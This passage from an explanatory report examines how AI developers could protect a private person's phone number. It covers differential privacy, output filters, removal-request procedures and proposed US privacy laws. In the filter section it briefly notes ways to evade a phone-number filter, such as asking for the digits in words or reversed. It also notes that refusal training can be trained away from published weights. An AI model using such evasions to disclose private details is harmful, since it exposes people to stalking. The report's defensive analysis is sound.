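Deduplication would help Pruitt less. Her phone number is on the permit, on the people-search page and in the neighbour's chat, but software that compares whole passages would keep all three because they share little except the ten digits. A model can also learn a detail from a single copy, since every address in the Enron experiment appeared only once in the training text. And developers sometimes reintroduce repetition on purpose. When Google trained a model called VaultGemma, it drew more heavily on its better sources, so the same document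 could enter the training mixture up to seven times.

### Differential privacy

A more ambitious approach, which Google tested with VaultGemma, is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one passage of training text can affect the finished model. In ordinary training, the developer calculates how each passage in a batch would change the weights, then applies the average. Differentially private training caps the change from each passage and adds random noise to the total. The model still learns patterns that occur in many passages, but it should not learn a phone number that occurs in only one.

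The guarantee has the same form as the one for approximate unlearning, with the same ε and δ, but it compares training with a passage to training without it. VaultGemma, which has a billion weights, has a guarantee of ε = 2 and δ of about one in ten billion for passages of 1,024 tokens. Training on one passage can therefore make an outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely (e² ≈ 7.4), apart from the tiny δ. If the model had a one in ten million chance of guessing the seven digits after Pruitt's area code, training on a passage that contained them could raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in ten million.

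The limit rises quickly when a number appears in several passages, because each one adds another 2 to the exponent. With three passages, the limit is e⁶ (about 400) times the chance of a lucky guess, which comes to one in 25,000. With seven, it is about 12%. Google's guarantee treats repeats of a document as separate passages, so a single web page that appeared seven times in the training data could raise the limit to 12%. The real chance is probably far lower. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in the blog post *VaultGemma* that the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one passage but can generally supply one that occurs in many.

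Google's researchers also tested for memorisation by giving each model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checking whether it continued with the next 50. VaultGemma never reproduced them, even approximately, while every ordinary Gemma model sometimes did.

The price is a much weaker model. Sinha and McKenna compare its usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

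| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B (not private) | GPT-2 XL (not private, 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Easy science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a description continues | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Correct claims in articles on AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| Correct claims in articles on science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

The last two rows come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026), in which each model wrote encyclopedia articles from a title and another model checked the claims against the real article. Gemma 3 also benefited from newer training methods, so differential privacy may not explain the whole gap. An ordinary Gemma 2 model trained on the same mixture as VaultGemma scored about as well as Gemma 3 on these articles, but it has twice as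 many weights.

Ramesh and colleagues found that when private models have failed to learn a fact, they tend to generate something false instead of leaving the fact out. This is a problem for phone numbers, because an invented number may belong to a stranger.

A billion weights is tiny for a language model in 2026. According to *JAX-Privacy* (2026), Google has also used differential privacy to further train existing models with several billion weights. This method suits customers' chats better than web pages, because the developer knows who wrote each chat and can limit the combined influence of each user's chats. But Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that it does nothing about what the model already learned from the web.

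### Refusals, filters and blocked pages

Developers also train models to decline requests for private details. Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution that includes privacy among the values to weigh. A model trained this way can use context, so it might give out a plumber's business number but not Pruitt's mobile. Pruitt's number may still be in the weights, though. In Wen and Li's test, some models kept identifying people despite an instruction to protect privacy. King and Saade add that further training can weaken a model's safeguards, even if the new data is harmless. That matters for developers that let customers adapt their models.

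An output filter is a separate program that checks each answer before the user sees it. A filter that removed every phone number would stop a chatbot from giving out a pharmacy's number, so it works better to block only the numbers on a protected list. If the filter strips out punctuation first, it catches both "(559) 555-0142" and "559.555.0142", but a user could still ask for the digits in words or in reverse order. Filtering by name is cruder, because a block on "Dolores Pruitt" affects every woman with that name. Sensitive subjects are even harder to filter. King and Saade point out that Social Security numbers are fairly easy to suppress, while a filter for a subject like mental health is likely to block too much.

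The filter would need an exception for numbers the user has typed in, or Pruitt couldn't ask the chatbot to tidy up her own CV. But the exception would also let a stranger type in a number and ask whose it is, as Novak did with Gemini. A filter that checks only for phone numbers wouldn't block the name in the answer.

When an answer comes from the web, the developer can also stop the chatbot from opening a particular page. Blocking the people-search page would hide Pruitt's address and relatives along with her number. Other sites probably have the same details, so the developer would do better to check the text of every page the chatbot opens against the list of protected numbers. Website owners can keep crawlers away with a file called robots.txt, which Anthropic's crawler obeys, but Pruitt can't add one to the county's website.

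### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer

OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains how anyone, with or without an account, can ask the company to keep personal information out of ChatGPT's answers. The person submits a form with the details ChatGPT gives out, links to the relevant chats, detailed reasons for removal and proof of identity, such as a government ID. OpenAI then weighs the request against free expression and the public interest. It considers whether the person has a public role, how old and sensitive the information is, and whether it comes from an official register.

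Pruitt has a good case on these criteria, because she is a private person and nobody needs her mobile number from an old porch permit. But she would have to send a link to a chat in which she got ChatGPT to give out the number, and she can't do that if it appears only in answer to a question she hasn't thought of. If OpenAI agrees to the request, ChatGPT should stop giving out the number, but websites and search engines will still show it. OpenAI does not mention any change to the training data or the weights. A product that another company has built on OpenAI's models might also still give out the number.

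Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says that laws such as the GDPR may let people object to the use of their data or have false details in Gemini's answers corrected. They can file a request in Google's Help Center or choose "Report legal issue" under an answer. Correction wouldn't help Pruitt, because her number is right, and as a Californian she can't rely on the GDPR to object. Google has a separate procedure for people who find images or videos of themselves made with Gemini without their consent.

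Anthropic asks for a name, an email address, the prompt, any web addresses involved, and screenshots or other details of the answer. It may also check the person's identity. Where the GDPR applies, it replies within a month, or three if the request is complex. Anthropic will make a "reasonable effort" to correct false statements about a person but warns that this may not always be possible.

Anthropic says it does not link personal details in its training data to individuals, which limits its ability to find what it holds about a particular person. A request may therefore fail before anyone considers its merits. This explanation is more convincing for names than for phone numbers, which a text search can find.

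### A DROP-style request to a developer

Suppose California extended DROP to frontier developers. On 10 January, a developer downloads a batch of requests that includes Pruitt's. It receives one code for her phone number, one for her email address, and one that combines her name, date of birth and ZIP code. It has until 24 February to act.

| Where her data is | What the developer can do | By 24 February? |
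|---|---|---|
| Phone number or email in chat logs and training data | Find it and replace it | Yes |
| Text that only names her | Work out which Dolores Pruitt it is about | Not reliably |
| Web pages the chatbot opens | Block the page or mask the number | Yes |
| The chatbot's answers | Filter out the number | Yes, for most wordings |
| Weights of the model in service | Replace the model later | No |
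| The next model | Train it on the cleaned text | No |
| Weights that others have downloaded | Nothing | Never |

Matching phone numbers is the easy part. The developer searches its stored text for anything that looks like a phone number and checks each match against the codes, as a broker would. Google trained VaultGemma on a dataset of 13 trillion tokens, perhaps 50 terabytes of text. A thousand processor cores, each checking 100 megabytes a second, would finish in under ten minutes.

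A developer that finds a match for Pruitt's phone number still has to work out what else to delete. A broker would erase the whole row, but the developer finds the number in the middle of a page. Replacing it with a placeholder leaves her address two lines above, unless someone works out that the address is hers too. Free text does have one advantage over a database if Pruitt shares a landline with her husband. A broker has to keep the records in that case, but the developer can mask the number for both of them.

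Names are much harder to match because a web page that mentions Dolores Pruitt will rarely include her date of birth and ZIP code, and the developer can't reproduce the combined code without all three. The state would have to send her name in readable form. The developer might then find 400 pages that mention a Dolores Pruitt, 30 of them about her and the rest about eleven other women. Deleting all 400 would erase 370 pages about people who hadn't asked for it and might not want it. Deleting only the pages that also contain her phone number or email address might catch five. A language model could sort the pages by person if it knew Pruitt's age, street and relatives, but the developer would then be compiling a profile of someone who had asked to be deleted.

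By the deadline, the developer can also add a hash of her phone number to the output filter, without changing the model's weights. Whenever the chatbot is about to give out a ten-digit number, the filter hashes it and checks whether the hash is on its list.

The training schedule determines how soon a model without her number replaces the current one. If the developer starts training a new model from scratch every nine months and releases it four months later, a request that arrives just before training begins takes effect in four months, and one that arrives just after takes 13. Releases in between don't help if the developer makes them by training the old model further, because they start from weights that contain whatever it learned about her.

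A crawler may collect the people-search page again before the next training run, so the developer has to keep Pruitt on a suppression list. King and Saade make the same point about filters, which require a developer to retain the information it wants to suppress. Hashing alone protects phone numbers poorly, so the developer could scramble each hash again with a secret key stored elsewhere. A thief without the key would then get nothing useful. This works less well for names, which people misspell and shorten. To catch "Dolly Pruitt of Fresno", the developer has to store her name in a form that software can compare with variants, so anyone who gets the list can read the names of people who want to be left alone.

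### Published weights

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues note that publishing a model's weights significantly raises the risk that somebody will extract training data from the model. Output filters and page blocks run on the developer's own servers, so they don't come with the download. Refusal training does, but whoever downloads the model can train it away. The only precautions left are those the developer took before or during training, such as screening, removing duplicates and differential privacy.

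The developer can publish a cleaner model later and ask hosting sites to take the old one down, but this doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. The developer would therefore need to deal with all outstanding requests before training a model it plans to publish.

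## What rules have been proposed for model developers, and what is said against them?

Proposals to protect people's data from AI developers differ mainly in when they would apply. Some would apply when a company copies a public record, some when a developer trains on it, and others when a chatbot repeats it. None of the proposals below had become law by early December 2026, and Congress is considering bills that would stop states from adopting several of them.

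### Extending the broker laws

The Stanford researchers who place data brokers and AI developers in one data ecosystem recommend more specific rules for brokers than for developers. In a Stanford HAI brief, they call on other states to pass broker registration laws with automated deletion requests, standard reporting and a right for individuals to sue. For developers, they write only that privacy protections must "extend to generative AI development", without specifying which ones. They don't call for a register of developers, a version of DROP for chatbots or a right to sue OpenAI. In the underlying study, Gueorguieva and colleagues come closer to proposing a register when they ask why every business covered by the CCPA doesn't have to register. That would include the large developers, but they leave it as a question.

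Gueorguieva and colleagues argue that people should be able to sue data brokers and combine their claims. Combining claims matters because hardly anyone would go to court alone over a phone number. In 2018, Californians were due to vote on a privacy initiative that included a general right to sue. To keep it off the ballot, legislators negotiated with the tech industry and passed the CCPA, which lets people sue only over security breaches. For anything else, they have to complain to CalPrivacy. Gueorguieva and colleagues argue that an agency with scarce resources can't deal with violations as common as those they found.

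A right to sue developers would need limits. At the $1,000 minimum damages in Daniel's Law, a claim for a million people in a training set would come to $1 billion, even if no chatbot had ever repeated their details. Legislators could avoid this by tying damages to actual disclosures.

A narrower New York bill would make data brokers disclose whether they have shared data with AI developers, as California already does, and charge them $100,000 a year to register, according to BillTrack50's *NY S09131*. The page shows no progress since the bill went to committee in February 2026.

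### Limiting the supply of public records

Sherman traces the problem further back, to companies' freedom to scrape, digitise and sell public records. If Dolores Pruitt's porch permit is in a filing cabinet, a stranger who wants to read it has to know roughly where she lives, visit the county office and ask for it. Once a people-search site has it, he needs only her name and perhaps her age. Sherman argues that this changes the risk so much that "publicly available" shouldn't mean the same thing in both cases.

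He holds AI developers partly responsible because they have lobbied for the right to scrape anything they consider public, which also protects the brokers. He hopes they will improve their chatbots' answers, but doesn't expect them to change their lobbying, because scraping is central to their business.

Cutting off the supply would protect Pruitt more broadly than any rule for chatbots, because it would also stop search engines and crawlers from copying her number from the people-search site. But public records also help journalists investigate officials and buyers check who owns a house. Castro (2026), in *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI*, adds that developers use government records to check their models' answers.

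A ban on republishing lawfully obtained records would also face the free-speech objections raised against Daniel's Law. A county could avoid most of those objections by blacking out phone numbers before it puts permits online, but that would not affect the copies companies already have.

### Consent before training

In July 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025). It would let people sue under federal law anyone who uses, collects, processes or sells their data without "express, prior consent". If the bill covers data from public records, Pruitt could sue a developer for training on her number without showing that a chatbot had ever repeated it.

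The bill also covers creative works. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill*, an announcement from Senator Hawley's office, Blumenthal argues that people need legal tools of their own, "not relying on government enforcement alone". California's 17 actions against brokers in two years give his argument some support. The bill would also void agreements that send such disputes to private arbitration, according to *S2367 AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act 2025*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. That could help Pruitt if she had accepted a chatbot's terms when she opened an account to get recipes.

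A developer can't ask permission from everyone named on billions of web pages, so a consent rule would force it to license text from people who had consented, filter people out or risk being sued. Castro argues that models trained only on licensed sources, such as news archives and academic journals, would do poorly with informal language, regional dialects and niche technical subjects. This is a strong objection to requiring consent for every page that mentions a person. It is much weaker against a rule limited to private people's contact details or health information, because a developer can remove those and keep the rest of the page.

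The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and wtfvote.us's tracking page, *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act*, lists no later action. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, though the senators could reintroduce it.

### Regulating what chatbots disclose

ICLE says liability should begin when a system discloses personal information or somebody misuses it. It argues that model weights alone don't cause the substantial injury the FTC must show before it can call a practice unfair.

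ICLE also reviews the federal laws on medical, financial, children's and video-rental data, and finds that each regulates only particular kinds of business. A hospital that used a model to reveal a patient's records could break the medical privacy law, but a developer that trained on web pages about patients generally would not. ICLE concludes that American law already concentrates on disclosure and misuse, but its review could also be read as a list of gaps in the law. ICLE sets aside whether training on personal data should be allowed, so its argument doesn't settle what developers may collect.

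Castro, who directs the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, defends training on public data. He would forbid AI systems to disclose "non-public personal information". He would also protect developers from liability for using public data if they obeyed opt-out signals from websites, filtered sensitive personal information with automated tools, and described their training data in general terms.

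Rules for outputs are easier to enforce than rules for weights, because a regulator can test a chatbot by asking it questions. But Castro's output rule would do little for Pruitt. Pruitt's phone number is on a public permit, so a chatbot that gave it out would not be disclosing non-public information. Only the county can put an opt-out signal on its website, and it has no particular reason to. The rule might not cover the addresses that Grok found on people-search sites either. To protect Pruitt, an output rule would have to cover private people's phone numbers and addresses wherever they came from, as Daniel's Law does for judges.

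### A general privacy law

King and Saade want a federal privacy law that limits what companies may collect about people and what brokers may collect and sell. They call it a necessary foundation. A developer couldn't escape such a law by arguing that it never sells data or that Pruitt once had an account.

King and Saade would add rules for AI developers rather than rely on the general law alone. Developers would have to remove certain kinds of personal data from scraped text, even if no privacy statute covered it. They could train on users' chats only with permission, and they would have to disclose the sources of all their training data and give users a clear way to request deletion. King and Saade also support limits on outputs, but only as a supplement, because developers can't anticipate every answer that might invade someone's privacy.

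King and Saade consider current methods of building large models incompatible with the principles of Europe's GDPR, such as collecting no more data than a stated purpose requires. Yet they find that neither European nor American rules have significantly changed what developers collect. A new general law could have as little effect unless it included specific duties and a regulator enforced them.

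Francis also raises the option of prohibiting particular harmful uses of data instead of regulating a whole class of companies. Data brokerage helps banks detect fraud, so rules for all brokers can obstruct useful work. A ban on giving strangers a private person's home address could apply equally to a people-search site, a search engine and a chatbot. This approach would avoid arguments about what counts as a broker, but legislators would have to identify each harmful use in advance.

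### Does the resemblance justify the same duties?

The argument for giving developers the same duties as data brokers depends on four premises: that developers collect data about people they have no relationship with, that those people can't see what is happening, that individual requests would give them real control, and that the burden on developers would be proportionate.

Developers have no direct relationship with most of the people whose information they scrape, but as Castro points out, search engines have also indexed personal information for decades. If collecting it without a relationship were enough to justify data broker duties, search engines would need the same duties. One reply is that a model may keep repeating what it learned from a deleted page, which a search engine would eventually drop. This is a better argument for filtering text before training than for copying the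 broker laws.

King and Saade also write that brokers' data may not currently be a main source for training, which weakens the link between the two industries. They say many developers use the data to supplement what they know about their own users and to target advertising. A developer that does this is an ordinary customer of brokers, so rules for brokers can already cover the sale.

The claim that people can't see how developers use their data is also open to dispute. Anyone can ask a chatbot about herself, whereas marketing brokers offer no public search. But from one harmless answer, Pruitt can learn little about how the chatbot would answer other questions, and nothing about the training set. King and Saade found that developers' privacy policies omit or obscure important practices, and they add that most users don't know that human workers may read their chats. These gaps support stronger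 disclosure rules, but disclosure alone would not let Pruitt fix the problems it revealed.

The premise about individual control is the weakest. Many brokers ignored the requests from van Kempen and colleagues, and even with DROP, only about 1.5% of Californians have asked for deletion. Even if developers honoured an equivalent request from all of them, they could still train on data about the other 98.5%.

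Gueorguieva and colleagues use Apple's tracking option as an example of how much design matters. When Apple first let iPhone owners limit tracking by advertisers, few did, because the option was buried in the settings. In 2021 Apple began asking people about tracking when they first opened an app, and use of the option rose sharply. Pruitt will never see a prompt like that when a developer scrapes a web page, so a default that protects her without her having to act would help her more than a right to object.

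Some harms don't depend on any one person's data. King and Saade cite research in which language models used to screen résumés preferred those with names associated with white people. An applicant who had her own data deleted would face the same bias. A white paper from Stanford HAI argues more generally that mass data collection harms society in ways that individual rights can't address.

Supporters of deletion rights can reply that someone hiding from a stalker needs help now, whatever the defaults are. That is a good reason to let people request deletion as a backup to filtering. But relying on requests alone could make things worse for people who don't ask, since removing some people's details from training data can lead a model to reveal other people's.

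Whether the burden is proportionate depends on what the rule requires. A small company can mask phone numbers before training, because Microsoft gives away a tool called Presidio that detects phone numbers, addresses and Social Security numbers. Retraining a model for each request would be ruinous for almost any developer. Flat fees are much harder on small companies, and a charge like New York's proposed $100,000 could put a three-person start-up out of business.

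Castro warns that start-ups in Europe already face substantial administrative costs. He counts 40 notable models from American organisations, 15 from Chinese ones and only three from the EU, and suggests that access to data may be part of the reason. He acknowledges that other factors matter, and differences in investment and computing power could explain much of the gap. A law could exempt small developers from fees and paperwork but still hold them to the rule against giving out home addresses. A start-up that adapts another company's model can't search training data it doesn't have, so the duty to search it would have to fall on the original developer.

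Another objection is that chatbots could lose useful information about public figures. If a senator could have every page about her removed from training data, chatbots would have less information about her votes and might give false accounts of them. ICLE points out that accurate information about real people can reduce false answers in some settings. An exception for matters of public concern would deal with most of this problem, and it need not cover private details such as her home phone number. The harder cases involve people who are only slightly public, such as a local builder who wants an accusation of cheating customers removed when his neighbours have reason to read it.

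### What Congress and the White House might override

Federal law could also override state rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against including a moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered too burdensome, and asked his advisers to prepare legislation to override conflicting state laws. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the order's effect depends on the courts and Congress.

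Dozens of AI bills were before Congress by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Three proposals matter most to this question.

The SECURE Data Act, a House Republican bill, would set a national privacy standard. At a June hearing, its supporters presented it as an alternative to Europe's rules (Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026)). They argued that small businesses can't keep up with 22 state privacy laws (IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026)). Hawaii's consumer protection office objected that the bill would prevent the state from passing stronger protections as new risks appeared (Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026)). Gueorguieva and colleagues note that the House Republicans' April proposal also gives individuals no right to sue.

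The Great American AI Act, a draft from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would block state laws "related to AI development" for three years, as GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) puts it. In exchange, it would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

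Senate negotiators were working on a third proposal in September. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

The final definitions and exceptions would decide which state rules survived. The general scope of the two House proposals suggests these outcomes:

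| State rule | Under the SECURE Data Act's ceiling | Under the three-year block on AI development laws |
|---|---|---|
| Broker registers, DROP and a right to sue brokers | At risk | Probably safe |
| A duty to filter personal data from training text | At risk | Blocked |
| A duty to disclose training data | Less clear | Blocked |
| A ban on chatbots giving out private addresses | At risk | Possibly safe, as a rule about use |
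| A rule that counties black out phone numbers | Probably safe | Probably safe |

The Senate draft could be worse for a state ban aimed at chatbots, because it would override state AI laws more generally. A law like Daniel's Law, which applies to any company that discloses an address, would have a better chance of surviving. These limits on states would not affect the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which would itself be federal law. AGORA describes the bill as a minimum standard that would leave stronger state laws in place.

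A federal privacy law could help or hurt Californians, depending on whether it set a minimum or a maximum for state protections. A minimum could give people in other states rights they lack now, while a maximum could take DROP away from Californians and stop Connecticut from launching the similar system it has planned.

Any of these bills that doesn't pass by early January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state AI laws to keep differing but thinks a federal standard is possible. Gueorguieva and colleagues report that disagreements over whether people can sue and whether federal law should override state laws have held up federal privacy bills since 2022. The new majority may be more willing to let people sue and to leave state laws alone, but its bills would need Trump's signature or enough Republican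 votes to override a veto.
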